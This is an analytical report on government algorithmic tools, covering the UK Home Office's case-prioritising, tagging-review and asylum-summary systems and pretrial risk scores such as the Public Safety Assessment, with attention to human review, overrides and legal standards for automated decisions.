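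Other evidence did not always help students. One student told the auditors that the Home Office's letter placed his test in Leicester, although he had taken it in London and had bank transactions showing he was there that day. The Home Office replied that he could still have used a stand-in. His bank records could not prove who sat the test, but the wrong city was a reason to check whether ETS had attached the right recording to his name.

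### What reversal left in place

In the United States, ICE could reactivate a student's record in seconds, but that did not restore a visa. Inside Higher Ed, a news site on universities, had tracked 1,800 cases over the previous month, but it reported after the hearing that more than 3,000 visas had actually been revoked. A student with a revoked visa may still be in the country lawfully, but needs a new one to return after a trip abroad. Revocation can also be grounds for deportation. Reactivating a record did not compensate students who had missed classes, paid lawyers or left the country because ICE had terminated it.

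The British cases lasted much longer, and even people who won completely could end up worse off than if their visas had never been cancelled. In 2020, the Home Office agreed to give people who won their appeals on human rights grounds permission to stay for two and a half years. Permanent residence is harder to get, because one route requires ten years of continuous lawful residence and a cancelled visa breaks the continuity. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The King on the Application of Md Shahadat Hossain* (2026) concerns a man whose alleged deception a tribunal had found not proved. In October 2025, the Upper Tribunal decided that the Home Office should treat his residence as unbroken. The Home Office appealed, and the Court of Appeal listed the case for July 2026.

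There is still no general compensation scheme. The PIE News' *TOEIC scandal* (2024) reports that 23 students who had won their appeals began claims for compensation in February 2024. The Home Office said it was "too soon" for a general scheme and preferred to consider each claim separately. Alice Hardy, the students' solicitor at Bindmans, said they had lost their homes, their livelihoods and the right to work, study and rent. According to Blackstone Chambers, the claims rely on data protection law, so the accuracy and handling of ETS's data are at issue again.

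In its defence to these claims, the Home Office repeated the accusation of fraud. In *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026), brought by a different Mr Hossain and others, the High Court prevented it from doing so against two claimants whom a tribunal had already cleared. The judge applied issue estoppel, a rule that stops a party from reopening a question a court has already decided between the same parties. She also held that the Home Office could not use the findings in *DK and RK* as evidence in the High Court, because that case concerned other people. The ruling awarded no damages. Garden Court Chambers' *No second bite of the cherry for Home Office*, written by the claimants' side, predicts that similar claims will now be easier to bring.

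A third claimant failed because the Home Office had given him permission to stay the day before his tribunal hearing, so no judge ever decided whether he had cheated. He could stay, but the Home Office could still repeat the accusation in court. Issue estoppel could also work against people who lost their appeals. If a tribunal had found that someone cheated, the Home Office could argue that the finding was final, even if the person had been unable to obtain their recording at the time.

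## The UK Home Office's case-prioritising and tagging-review tools

In the TOEIC cancellations, the Home Office worked from a list an outside company had drawn up. It also has its own software for picking people out of its records. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) suggests whose case officials should look at next and what action they should consider. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) suggests whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. A third tool uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims.

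Most of the public evidence about IPIC and EMRT was released because campaigners and lawyers asked for it. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (2024) reports that the Home Office explained how IPIC worked only after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the regulator. The charity has since published the disclosed documents alongside its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. The documents, many of them partly redacted, include a data protection impact assessment, manuals for caseworkers and managers, training guides and the forms that officials fill in when they review a tag.

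### From a rule to a recommendation

The fullest official description of IPIC is in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. Home Office staff write "business rules" that include or exclude records meeting certain conditions and attach a possible next action to those that remain. The real rules are secret, but one might, for example, select people who have lost their appeals and hold a valid passport, and suggest that an official consider removing them from the UK. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the software ranks the remaining cases by priority.

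Like ICE's Risk Classification Assessment, IPIC applies rules that people wrote. It uses personal data that, according to Privacy International, includes nationality, health and vulnerabilities, time in detention, criminal records, links to other people, and GPS data for those who wear a tag. Its recommendations inform decisions about detention, removal, voluntary departure, access to services and referral to other departments.

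A rule that works as intended can still select the wrong person if a record is wrong. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which Home Office records gave an incorrect name, photograph or immigration status. The department told the requester that it checks all its data and rules once a year by randomly sampling from a rule or feature. This check may find a badly written rule, but it is much less likely to find an error in one person's record before an official acts on it.

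### Accepting and rejecting

The caseworker must accept or reject each recommendation. The table combines the Home Office's description with what Privacy International found in the training material.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The suggested action is appropriate | The suggested action is not appropriate |
| Written explanation | Not required | Required |
| Time allowed to change the answer | Shorter | Longer |
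| Next step | Staff must enter the action in the main casework system before it can happen | The caseworker does not take up the suggestion |

Privacy International calls the differences between the two columns "design nudges" and asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping the recommendations. The Home Office replies that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept. It also points out that accepting a recommendation does not itself carry out the recommended action.

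The explanation requirement is better evidence of a nudge than the time limits are, because it makes accepting quicker than rejecting. It also means that a wrongly selected person's file may contain no reasoning. The time limits are harder to interpret because a longer period for changing a rejection could encourage managers to press for a different answer, but could also reassure caseworkers that rejecting is safe. If the aim were careful review, the longer period would probably apply to acceptances, since they can lead to enforcement.

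Neither feature shows how often officials reject a recommendation. As ICE's officers showed, having to give reasons does not always stop reviewers from overriding a tool. IPIC presumably records every acceptance and rejection, so the Home Office could provide the figures. A low rejection rate could reflect either uncritical acceptance or good rules. It would help to know how the rate varies by rule and by caseworker, and how often staff reject recommendations in a sample to which the department has deliberately added errors.

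### What the redactions hide

In October 2023, a requester asked the Home Office for the training materials, the latest impact assessment and the information that caseworkers see with a recommendation. A year later the department released redacted versions. It said the redacted passages would show people how to make their cases a low priority, or disclose unannounced enforcement operations. Much of the redacted material concerns the filters and "workgroups" in IPIC and the factors caseworkers consider, such as barriers to taking action against a person.

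The requester replied that knowing what a system recommends does not tell a migrant how to get a different recommendation, because the migrant would also need to know the factors and their weights, and be able to control them. In November 2024 the ICO sided with the Home Office. Its officer had read the withheld passages and accepted that publishing them would be likely to prejudice immigration control, the lower of the two standards the law allows.

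The Home Office's argument for secrecy is reasonable for some of this material. Someone who learned that a certain barrier takes a case off the list might try to create one, although nobody can change their date of birth to avoid a rule. The argument is much weaker for the list of actions that IPIC can recommend, because knowing that the software can suggest removal doesn't help a person avoid it. The secrecy also limits what outsiders can conclude about human review. They know which buttons the caseworker presses, but not enough about what is on the screen to judge whether the caseworker could spot a mistake.

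The decisions that IPIC affects are in dispute. The Home Office told the requester that it does not use the tool for visa applications, removal directions, or decisions to grant bail or set bail conditions. Privacy International found that training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, "returns" and the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit. The department replied that the requester's list did not cover every kind of casework and that it was entitled to answer the exact question asked. It did not name the missing processes. The ICO accepted this reply and disagreed that the training guide indicated wider use.

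Both accounts may be accurate, since software can prompt an official to consider removing someone without recommending the formal order. But the Home Office gave the ICO two different descriptions of the tool. In one passage, IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should prioritise. In another, it recommends a next action, and accepting the recommendation means that "the immigration action is appropriate". Under the second description, a caseworker who accepts has taken a view on what should happen to the person, beyond agreeing to open a file.

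### The tag review and the harm score

The consequences of EMRT's output are easier to trace because it deals with people who are already under surveillance. The Home Office reviews each person's electronic monitoring every three months. A person can stay on the ankle tag or move to a "non-fitted device", which they carry. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* (2025) explains that people with this device have to submit biometric information several times a day. Like the tag, the device also tracks their location.

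EMRT calculates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time a person must spend on the ankle tag before they can move to the other device. It can also recommend whether the person should move at a particular review. According to Home Office figures cited by Computer Weekly, EMRT was used in more than 1,700 reviews in 80 days of 2023, or about 21 a day.

Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) argues that the tool leaves the reviewer too little to decide. The official can accept or reject the recommendation, which usually means choosing between the tag and the non-fitted device (NFD). The charity published three review forms, and their titles are consistent with this: "EM Maintained", "Already on NFD" and "NFD Suitable". None is for ending the monitoring. The Home Office may use another form or procedure for that, but these three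 would not prompt an official to consider it.

The charity also found what appears to be an unpublished policy on tags that lose contact with the monitoring system. The Home Office seems to treat any loss of contact as a breach of bail, and EMRT uses it to assess whether the person has complied. A tag can lose contact because the wearer deliberately let the battery run down, or because the battery or signal failed. If the software records all of these as breaches, a reviewer sees a history of non-compliance with no sign that the equipment may have caused it. The wearer could explain the gap only if they knew that the Home Office had counted it against them.

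### Privacy International's complaint

Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools on 18 August 2025. Many of its arguments concern people who cannot contest the processing of their data because they do not know about it. It says that people subject to IPIC received no information about the tool, and that tag wearers received inconsistent information about EMRT that did not explain how much of their data it used. The charity also argues that the Home Office's legal grounds, "performance of a public task" and "substantial public interest", are too vague for anyone to foresee when the tools will process their data.

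The charity also objects to the amount of data involved. It argues that the Home Office never assessed whether the tools needed so much sensitive information, or whether a less intrusive method would work. Officials had collected some of the data for other purposes. IPIC may keep certain data for at least five years after the Home Office has deleted the rest of a person's information, and the charity found no time limit for EMRT.

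IPIC lets managers filter cases by nationality, which the charity argues could discriminate directly. The tool also uses "associations data", which links people to others who have had contact with the criminal justice system. The charity argues that this could disadvantage groups whom the police stop and arrest more often. In 2020, the Home Office withdrew an earlier algorithm for sorting visa applications after a legal challenge over its use of nationality. However, nationality can be relevant to which removals are possible, because some countries readily accept people whom Britain removes and others do not. The Equality Act 2010 also allows ministers to authorise some differences of treatment by nationality in immigration work.

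Reviewing recommendations one at a time would not detect this kind of discrimination. Suppose 10,000 people match a rule, and officials have time to consider 500. If a manager filters the list so that all 500 come from one country, a caseworker may review each case carefully and correctly find that each person is liable to removal. The unequal treatment is in how the 500 were selected, and a reviewer could see it only by comparing them with the other 9,500.

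Privacy International argues that the nudges in both tools encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that the guidance for caseworkers is unclear and inconsistent. It sees a separate problem with the harm score, because the software appears to set the minimum tagging period without meaningful human involvement. The charity regards this as a decision made solely by automated processing.

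The charity's most easily verified point is that the Home Office carried out no data protection impact assessment for EMRT. According to the charity, the department relied on the IPIC assessment because the two tools worked in similar ways. That is hard to reconcile with the department's statement in the freedom of information case that it does not use IPIC for decisions about bail conditions, since a GPS tag is a bail condition. The tools also have different legal bases, the Immigration Act 1971 for IPIC and the Immigration Act 2016 for tagging.

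Privacy International wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to bring them within the law. The Home Office had not replied when Computer Weekly published its article. Its known defence dates from the 2024 case and covers only IPIC, not the harm score. The Home Office said then that a person reviews every IPIC recommendation before the department makes a decision that affects an irregular migrant. That review is a safeguard against the software acting alone, but the defence does not address the complaint about how the review works.

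Computer Weekly's headline says that the ICO is investigating, but the article quotes no statement from the regulator, and the ICO has published no ruling on the complaint. In its November 2024 decision, the ICO accepted the Home Office's account of human review, but it was deciding only whether to release documents and found the requester's data protection points largely irrelevant to that question. After an earlier complaint by Privacy International about tagging, however, the ICO issued an enforcement notice because the Home Office had failed to assess how intrusive continuous GPS tracking was, a failing similar to the missing EMRT assessment.

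### What the Open Rights Group adds

In October 2026, the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group published a 105-page study, *Automated Discrimination*. The accompanying press release, *New report*, lists IPIC among the tools in current use and still describes it as opaque. The list also includes software that flags possible sham marriages with a red or green light, tools for searching migrants' phones, and Cerberus, a programme for assessing risk at the border.

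The study's main contribution is to show that information is hard to get about much more than IPIC. Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* (2026) quotes the study's criticism that the public cannot find out whether Cerberus uses fixed rules or machine learning. Without knowing which it uses, outsiders cannot judge what a human reviewer would need to check. The press release and the news summary give no rejection rates or error rates for IPIC, so the central factual question about it is no closer to an answer than it was in 2025.

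### The 2025 Act's test

When Privacy International complained, Article 22 of the UK GDPR generally gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

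The Act is more permissive than the old rule. A public body may now make most significant decisions by software alone if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22B sets stricter limits on such decisions when they rest even partly on "special category" data, which includes health, ethnicity and biometric identification but not criminal convictions. These decisions require either explicit consent or both a legal basis for the decision and a substantial public interest.

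Neither article defines "meaningful" further. The ICO's more specific guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, is that reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, weigh it against all the available data and consider other relevant factors. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they assessed its output, the ICO may regard the decisions as solely automated. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations under Article 22D declaring that human involvement in certain kinds of case does or does not count as meaningful. The government could therefore decide whether human review of its own tools' output meets the standard.

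On the evidence available, IPIC would probably pass, but narrowly. The Home Office can argue that moving a case up a list is not a significant decision, and that an official with full authority makes the decision that follows. It would have difficulty proving that officials assess the recommendations, because a caseworker who accepts one does not have to write anything down. A court might also examine the claim that IPIC involves no profiling more closely than the ICO, which accepted it in 2024. The requester in that case wrote that the Home Office considered the tool to be profiling with a significant effect on people. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate something about a person, such as their behaviour or reliability. Selecting records by nationality may not amount to profiling, but rules that combine compliance, associations and vulnerability come much closer.

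The rules on automated decisions are more likely to apply to EMRT. Months of round-the-clock tracking surely count as a significant effect, and a harm score evaluates a person by any ordinary reading. If officials cannot shorten the minimum period that the score sets, no human is involved in that part of the decision. The Home Office could keep the score and still comply by telling tag wearers about it and giving them a way to contest it. If the score uses health or other special category data, the department would also have to satisfy Article 22B. By Privacy International's account, tag wearers did not get enough information to meet the requirement to tell them about the score. The three-monthly recommendation is a closer case because an official accepts or rejects it. Whether that is enough human involvement depends on whether the official can examine the basis for the recommendation and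 choose to end the monitoring.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

IPIC's output directs the caseworker to a file, but the Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool could replace part of the reading. It uses a large language model to summarise the transcript of an asylum interview, in which the applicant explains what they fear and why. The official deciding the claim tests that account for detail and consistency, so the decision can depend on a date or on the explanation for an apparent contradiction.

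The Home Office piloted the tool and published the results in April 2025 as *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*. The summaries saved an estimated average of 23 minutes per case. Nine per cent of them were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the department removed these from the pilot. Fewer than half of the users said the tool gave them the correct information.

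The last two figures are hard to reconcile if the 9% includes every faulty summary. Users may have been judging whether a summary included everything they needed, which is a stricter standard than having no obvious fault. Whoever checked the summaries may also have missed some errors. The 9% also combines missing references, which slow the reader down, with invented facts, which are much more serious because they can lead to a wrongful refusal.

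Cutting 23 minutes from each of 1,000 cases would save about 383 hours. If the fault rate stayed at 9%, 90 of the summaries would be faulty, and caseworkers would have to find them. The surest way is to read the whole transcript, which would use up much or all of the time saved. Caseworkers who skip the transcript to save time have to spot faults from the summary alone.

Caseworkers can catch additions to a summary more easily than omissions. Electronic Immigration Network reports the Open Rights Group's warning that the tools can make a summary inaccurate or add things the applicant never said. A caseworker can catch an addition by checking its reference against the transcript, but an omission has no reference to check. Suppose an applicant gives two different dates for an arrest and later explains that the police detained him twice. If the summary includes both dates but leaves out the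 explanation, every line is accurate, yet the applicant appears to be lying. Caseworkers may catch almost no omissions unless they also read the transcript or remember the interview.

An official can reject an IPIC recommendation using facts that the software did not select. An official who relies on a summary, however, may be checking the tool against facts it selected. That official still has complete authority over the claim but lacks the information needed for meaningful involvement.

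The applicant is the person most likely to spot what a summary leaves out, because they know what they said. Open Rights Group quotes the Scottish National Party MP Pete Wishart, who criticises the Home Office for not telling asylum applicants when it uses AI in their cases. A refused applicant can compare the decision with the transcript and raise the omission on appeal. But if they do not know that the official may have worked from a summary, they could easily mistake the omission for disbelief and spend the appeal trying to prove something they had already explained.

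## The Public Safety Assessment in bail hearings

Defendants at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, could challenge the software's output more easily than immigration detainees or asylum applicants usually can. The judge and the lawyers on both sides received the same printout from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk assessment instrument, and could argue about it. The county also let researchers withhold the printout in a randomly chosen half of cases. Their trial is much stronger evidence of how a score affects decisions than anything ICE or the Home Office has published.

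Researchers funded by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, finished developing the PSA in 2013. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the developers wanted an instrument that would work anywhere in the United States and would not require an interview with the arrested person. More than 40 jurisdictions have adopted the PSA, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*.

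### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Court staff look up nine facts about the defendant, and software calculates the results. Fresno County's *Public Safety Assessment* lists these facts. The PSA does not use race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

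The weights are public, so anyone can score a hypothetical defendant. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting while he is waiting for trial on another charge. He has one misdemeanour conviction, for which he did not go to jail, and he missed a court date last year.

| Factor | His record | Missing court | New arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | Not used | 2 | 0 |
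| Current offence is violent | No | Not used | Not used | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violent conviction | None | Not used | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 | Not used |
| Missed hearing before that | No | 0 | Not used | Not used |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | No | Not used | 0 | Not used |
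| Points | | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Result | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

The pending charge adds the most to his new-arrest score, although no court has decided whether he is guilty of it. If prosecutors had dropped it a week earlier, that score would have been 3. A guilty plea to a misdemeanour with no jail sentence would have had the same effect, because he already has the one point for misdemeanour convictions. If he had been 23, he would have scored 4.

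Each jurisdiction writes its own matrix to turn the scores into advice for the judge, as Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* recommends. For the same defendant, one county could advise release with a monthly phone call and another could advise cash bail. In Dane County, the matrix recommended a type of bail and a level of supervision, and the judge was free to ignore both.

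*PSA Requirements* (2022), Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's rules for courts that use the instrument, forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand or combine them into one. It also requires every report to list the results for all nine factors, so a judge can see when a high score comes mainly from an untried charge.

### The Dane County trial

At a first hearing in Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner chooses between two kinds of bail. A signature bond lets the person leave on a promise to return, while cash bail requires a deposit first. Some people pay cash bail and are released, and some people with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

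The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and covered people who were still in custody at their first hearing, so it left out those who had received a citation instead of being taken to jail or had already paid the standard bail for a misdemeanour. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. In even-numbered cases, the court received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, while odd-numbered cases went ahead without one. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family.

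Random assignment mattered because the county was making other reforms at the same time. It had shortened the wait for a first hearing, expanded text-message reminders and replaced some arrests with citations. A comparison of results before and after the PSA was introduced could have mixed the PSA's effects with those of the other reforms.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the counts for 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data, about 40% of all cases enrolled. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

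| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Total signature bonds | 705 | 705 |

Judges who did not see the PSA's recommendation still made the choice it recommended in 70% of cases. The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. An agency that reports only how often its staff accept a tool's output therefore reveals little about the tool's influence, since staff might have made most of those decisions anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report 70% as the agreement rate for judges with the printout, but the published counts show that this was the rate for judges without it.

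The Public Safety Assessment printout changed which defendants received cash bail but had little effect on how many did. Judges who saw it still rejected almost half of its recommendations for cash bail, but only about a ninth of those for signature bonds. In contrast, ICE officers rejected most recommendations to release people and almost none to detain them.

A hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin shows how the score could settle a close case. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, including one over a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail, and the public defender asked for a signature bond. The commissioner called it a close call, followed the PSA and ordered the signature bond.

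### Effects on missed hearings and new arrests

Danser, Greiner and colleagues published the final results in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that bail decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, like the invented shoplifter, 45% received a signature bond when the court had the printout and 58% when it did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

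These changes had no detectable effect on later outcomes. During the pretrial period, 28% of people in the printout group and 27% in the other group had at least one new arrest or citation, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant difference in missed hearings, violent arrests, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. In the first-year data that Imai and colleagues used, 29.7% of people in the printout group and 29.3% in the other group missed a hearing. The overall rate is 18% in a later version of those data, so the similarity between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

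Danser and colleagues offer two explanations and describe both as best guesses. The first is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County. Among released people, those with high scores for missing court missed hearings only slightly more often than those with low scores. Policy Research Associates also found that this score had poor validity in a study of 4,570 cases in Pennington County, South Dakota.

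The other explanation is that the type of bail had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave well under cash bail but not under a signature bond. The rest would behave the same way under either. If the printout changed about 6% of decisions, and 5% of those people responded to the type of bail, it would have changed the outcome in roughly three cases per 1,000. A trial with a few thousand cases could not detect an effect that small, even if the PSA had predicted behaviour perfectly.

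Supporters of the PSA can fairly object that the trial tested the printout by itself. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) claims that the instrument is associated with better results "in combination with other pretrial improvements". MDRC's study of Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, also evaluates the PSA together with related policy changes. But if the combination improves results, court reminders or faster hearings may be responsible, and a county could adopt those without a risk score.

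Dane County ended randomization four years before the final report. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020.

### Judge alone, judge with score and score alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues examined whether the printout made decisions more accurate. They judged each decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond. Cash bail was a false positive if the person would have complied, and a signature bond was a false negative if the person then missed court or was arrested.

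Because of the selective labels problem, researchers can observe the false negatives but not the false positives. Random assignment partly solves this. Let *TN* be the share of all cases in which the judge orders a signature bond and the person complies, and *FP* the share in which the judge orders cash bail for someone who would have complied. Together they make up everyone who would comply on a signature bond. Since chance decided which cases got the printout, this total should be the same in both groups, so

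*FP*(with) − *FP*(without) = *TN*(without) − *TN*(with).

Researchers can observe both terms on the right. If 600 of every 1,000 people received a signature bond and complied without the printout, and 620 did with it, the printout spared 20 people per 1,000 unnecessary cash bail. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many such cases there were in total.

The calculation assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the bail decision. It also assumes that judges did not apply what they learned from printouts to cases without one. A judge who had seen hundreds of printouts might start giving more weight to pending charges in every case, which would make the two groups look more alike. The researchers reduced this risk by using only each person's first case.

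The study found no significant difference in accuracy between judges with and without the assessment printout. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large improvement is unlikely. The printout also did not make judges noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

No case in the trial was decided by the score alone, so that comparison is less certain. When the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge ordered cash bail, nobody can check which was right. The researchers calculated the best and worst results for the PSA that were consistent with the data. Even at best, following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did, although for white and female defendants the difference was not significant for every outcome.

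Whether the judges or the PSA did better overall depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail order is compared with the event it is meant to prevent. For missed hearings, the judges did clearly better if an unnecessary order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For arrests for violent crime, the threshold is 0.35 times. Below those values, neither was clearly better. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

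These results are weaker evidence of judges' skill than they appear, because the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges without the printout ordered it in 25%. A stricter system will usually produce more false positives, even if it ranks people by risk equally well. The effect is greatest for violent arrests, which only about 50 people per 1,000 had. Even if all 50 were among the roughly 360 per 1,000 recommended for cash bail, at least 310 recommendations would count as errors on that measure. The county could have reduced that number by changing its matrix, without changing the PSA's scores.

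The researchers acknowledge that their definition of a correct decision is also limited. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have missed court on a signature bond, even if they would have missed it on cash bail as well. If bail influences only one person in 20, many of these correct decisions had no effect on whether the person came to court.

The researchers also looked for cases in which the printout was worth showing. They found only those with fairly high scores and a violence flag, and the gain was about one fewer error per 100 cases. They gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and its decisions too included more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' did. That result may not hold for newer models or differently worded instructions.

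### Studies that favour the algorithm

The best-known evidence for using algorithms in bail decisions comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and co-authors (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past cases and simulated the results of letting it decide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the model could have cut misconduct, mainly missed hearings, by up to 24.7%, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct. Racial disparities would have fallen in either case.

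The New York judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They were most likely to release a high-risk person whose latest charge was minor, and they treated some low-risk people as dangerous because the charge was serious. The extra people whom stricter judges detained came from every level of predicted risk, rather than only from the next riskiest.

Kleinberg and co-authors dealt with the unseen outcomes by using differences in leniency between judges. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and another releases 80. If the court assigns cases at random, the two judges see similar people. The algorithm can select ten more to detain from the 90 whom the lenient judge released. The behaviour of all 90 is on record, so researchers can compare the algorithm's remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. For people whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers tested a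 range of assumptions.

The method works only if lenient and strict judges are about equally good at using facts missing from the data, and if judges are pursuing the goal on which the researchers score them. The second assumption is reasonable for bail in New York, where the law told these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' goals and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing judges' decisions where those mistakes occurred improved results, but the case for replacing every decision depended on how one weighed detention against misconduct.

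Angelova and colleagues studied mid-Atlantic judges who were shown a risk score, and found that most of the judges did worse than the algorithm. To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, the researchers grouped defendants by risk score and measured how misconduct changed between strict and lenient judges. They then extended that trend to the case where everyone in a group is released. The estimates will be wrong if the trend changes sharply among defendants whom even the most lenient judges would detain.

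The weaker judges' overrides widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so these judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. The overrides of the best 10% of judges generally narrowed the gap. The two groups of judges had similar politics and years of experience, but fewer of the best judges had worked in law enforcement.

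| | Dane County | New York City | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PSA and the county's matrix | Model built by the researchers | Points score the city already used |
| Did judges see it? | In half of cases | No | Yes |
| How strict was the algorithm? | Stricter than the judges | Matched to the judges | Matched to the judges |
| Unseen outcomes | Best and worst cases | Lenient judges' cases, then a range of assumptions | Trend from strict to lenient judges |
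| Result | Score alone ordered more unnecessary cash bail | Algorithm did better | Algorithm did better than 90% of judges |

The results conflict less than they seem to. The New York and mid-Atlantic studies tested how well an algorithm ranks people, while the Dane County comparison tested a ranking and a local threshold together. The New York model could also capture patterns that the PSA's nine factors with whole-number weights cannot. An algorithm can probably rank defendants better than most judges do, but no one has shown that the PSA does so in Dane County. The New York gains also depend on the algorithm's choices taking effect, and a judge who only receives advice may not follow it.

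### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consult a risk score when setting bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly. Judges gradually returned to their old bail-setting habits.

The law also made release without payment the default for people with low or moderate scores, though judges could override it. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with larger white populations also changed their practice more, which widened the statewide gap between Black and white defendants.

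Virginia introduced a risk instrument for sentencing in 2003, partly to divert low-risk offenders from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from its advice and that its influence weakened over time. Race was again one of the factors that predicted departures, and Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice suggested.

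Judges were also more likely to depart from the tool's advice when the offender was young, but toward leniency. Many courts treat youth as a reason for mercy, whereas risk instruments add points for it, as the PSA does for anyone under 23. A judge who gives a young offender a shorter sentence than the tool advises may agree with the prediction and still think prison is wrong. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem. It makes overrides in sentencing harder to evaluate than overrides in bail, where risk is usually the only legal consideration.

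Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the advice consistently would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. They handled selective labels more simply than the bail studies did, by assuming that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned the more dangerous people within each score group, reoffending would have risen more than estimated.

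### Modest effects and frequent overrides

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which using risk instruments was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (0.85). More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the reviewers rely more on the Dane County trial. They cite only its interim analyses, but the final results support the same conclusion.

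A recommendation's effect can be small on average but larger in borderline cases, where it can decide whether a defendant is released. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, release rates fell sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. In Dane County, the average change in agreement was under six percentage points, but signature bonds fell by 13 percentage points among people with a new-arrest score of 5.

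The high override rates support the reviewers' view that judges do not rely too much on the scores. But judges who feel free to disagree with the scores can still do so in the wrong cases, as most of the mid-Atlantic judges did.

### What could make courts different

These judges and ICE officers may both have followed the software when it agreed with their usual decisions, so part of the difference between them may not come from the courtroom setting. Judges in Dane County ordered signature bonds in three-quarters of cases whether or not they had the printout, so they mostly rejected recommendations that were stricter than their usual practice. ICE officers usually detained people, so they mostly rejected recommendations to release. The Dane County cases without a printout support this explanation for the judges, since they show what the judges did without advice.

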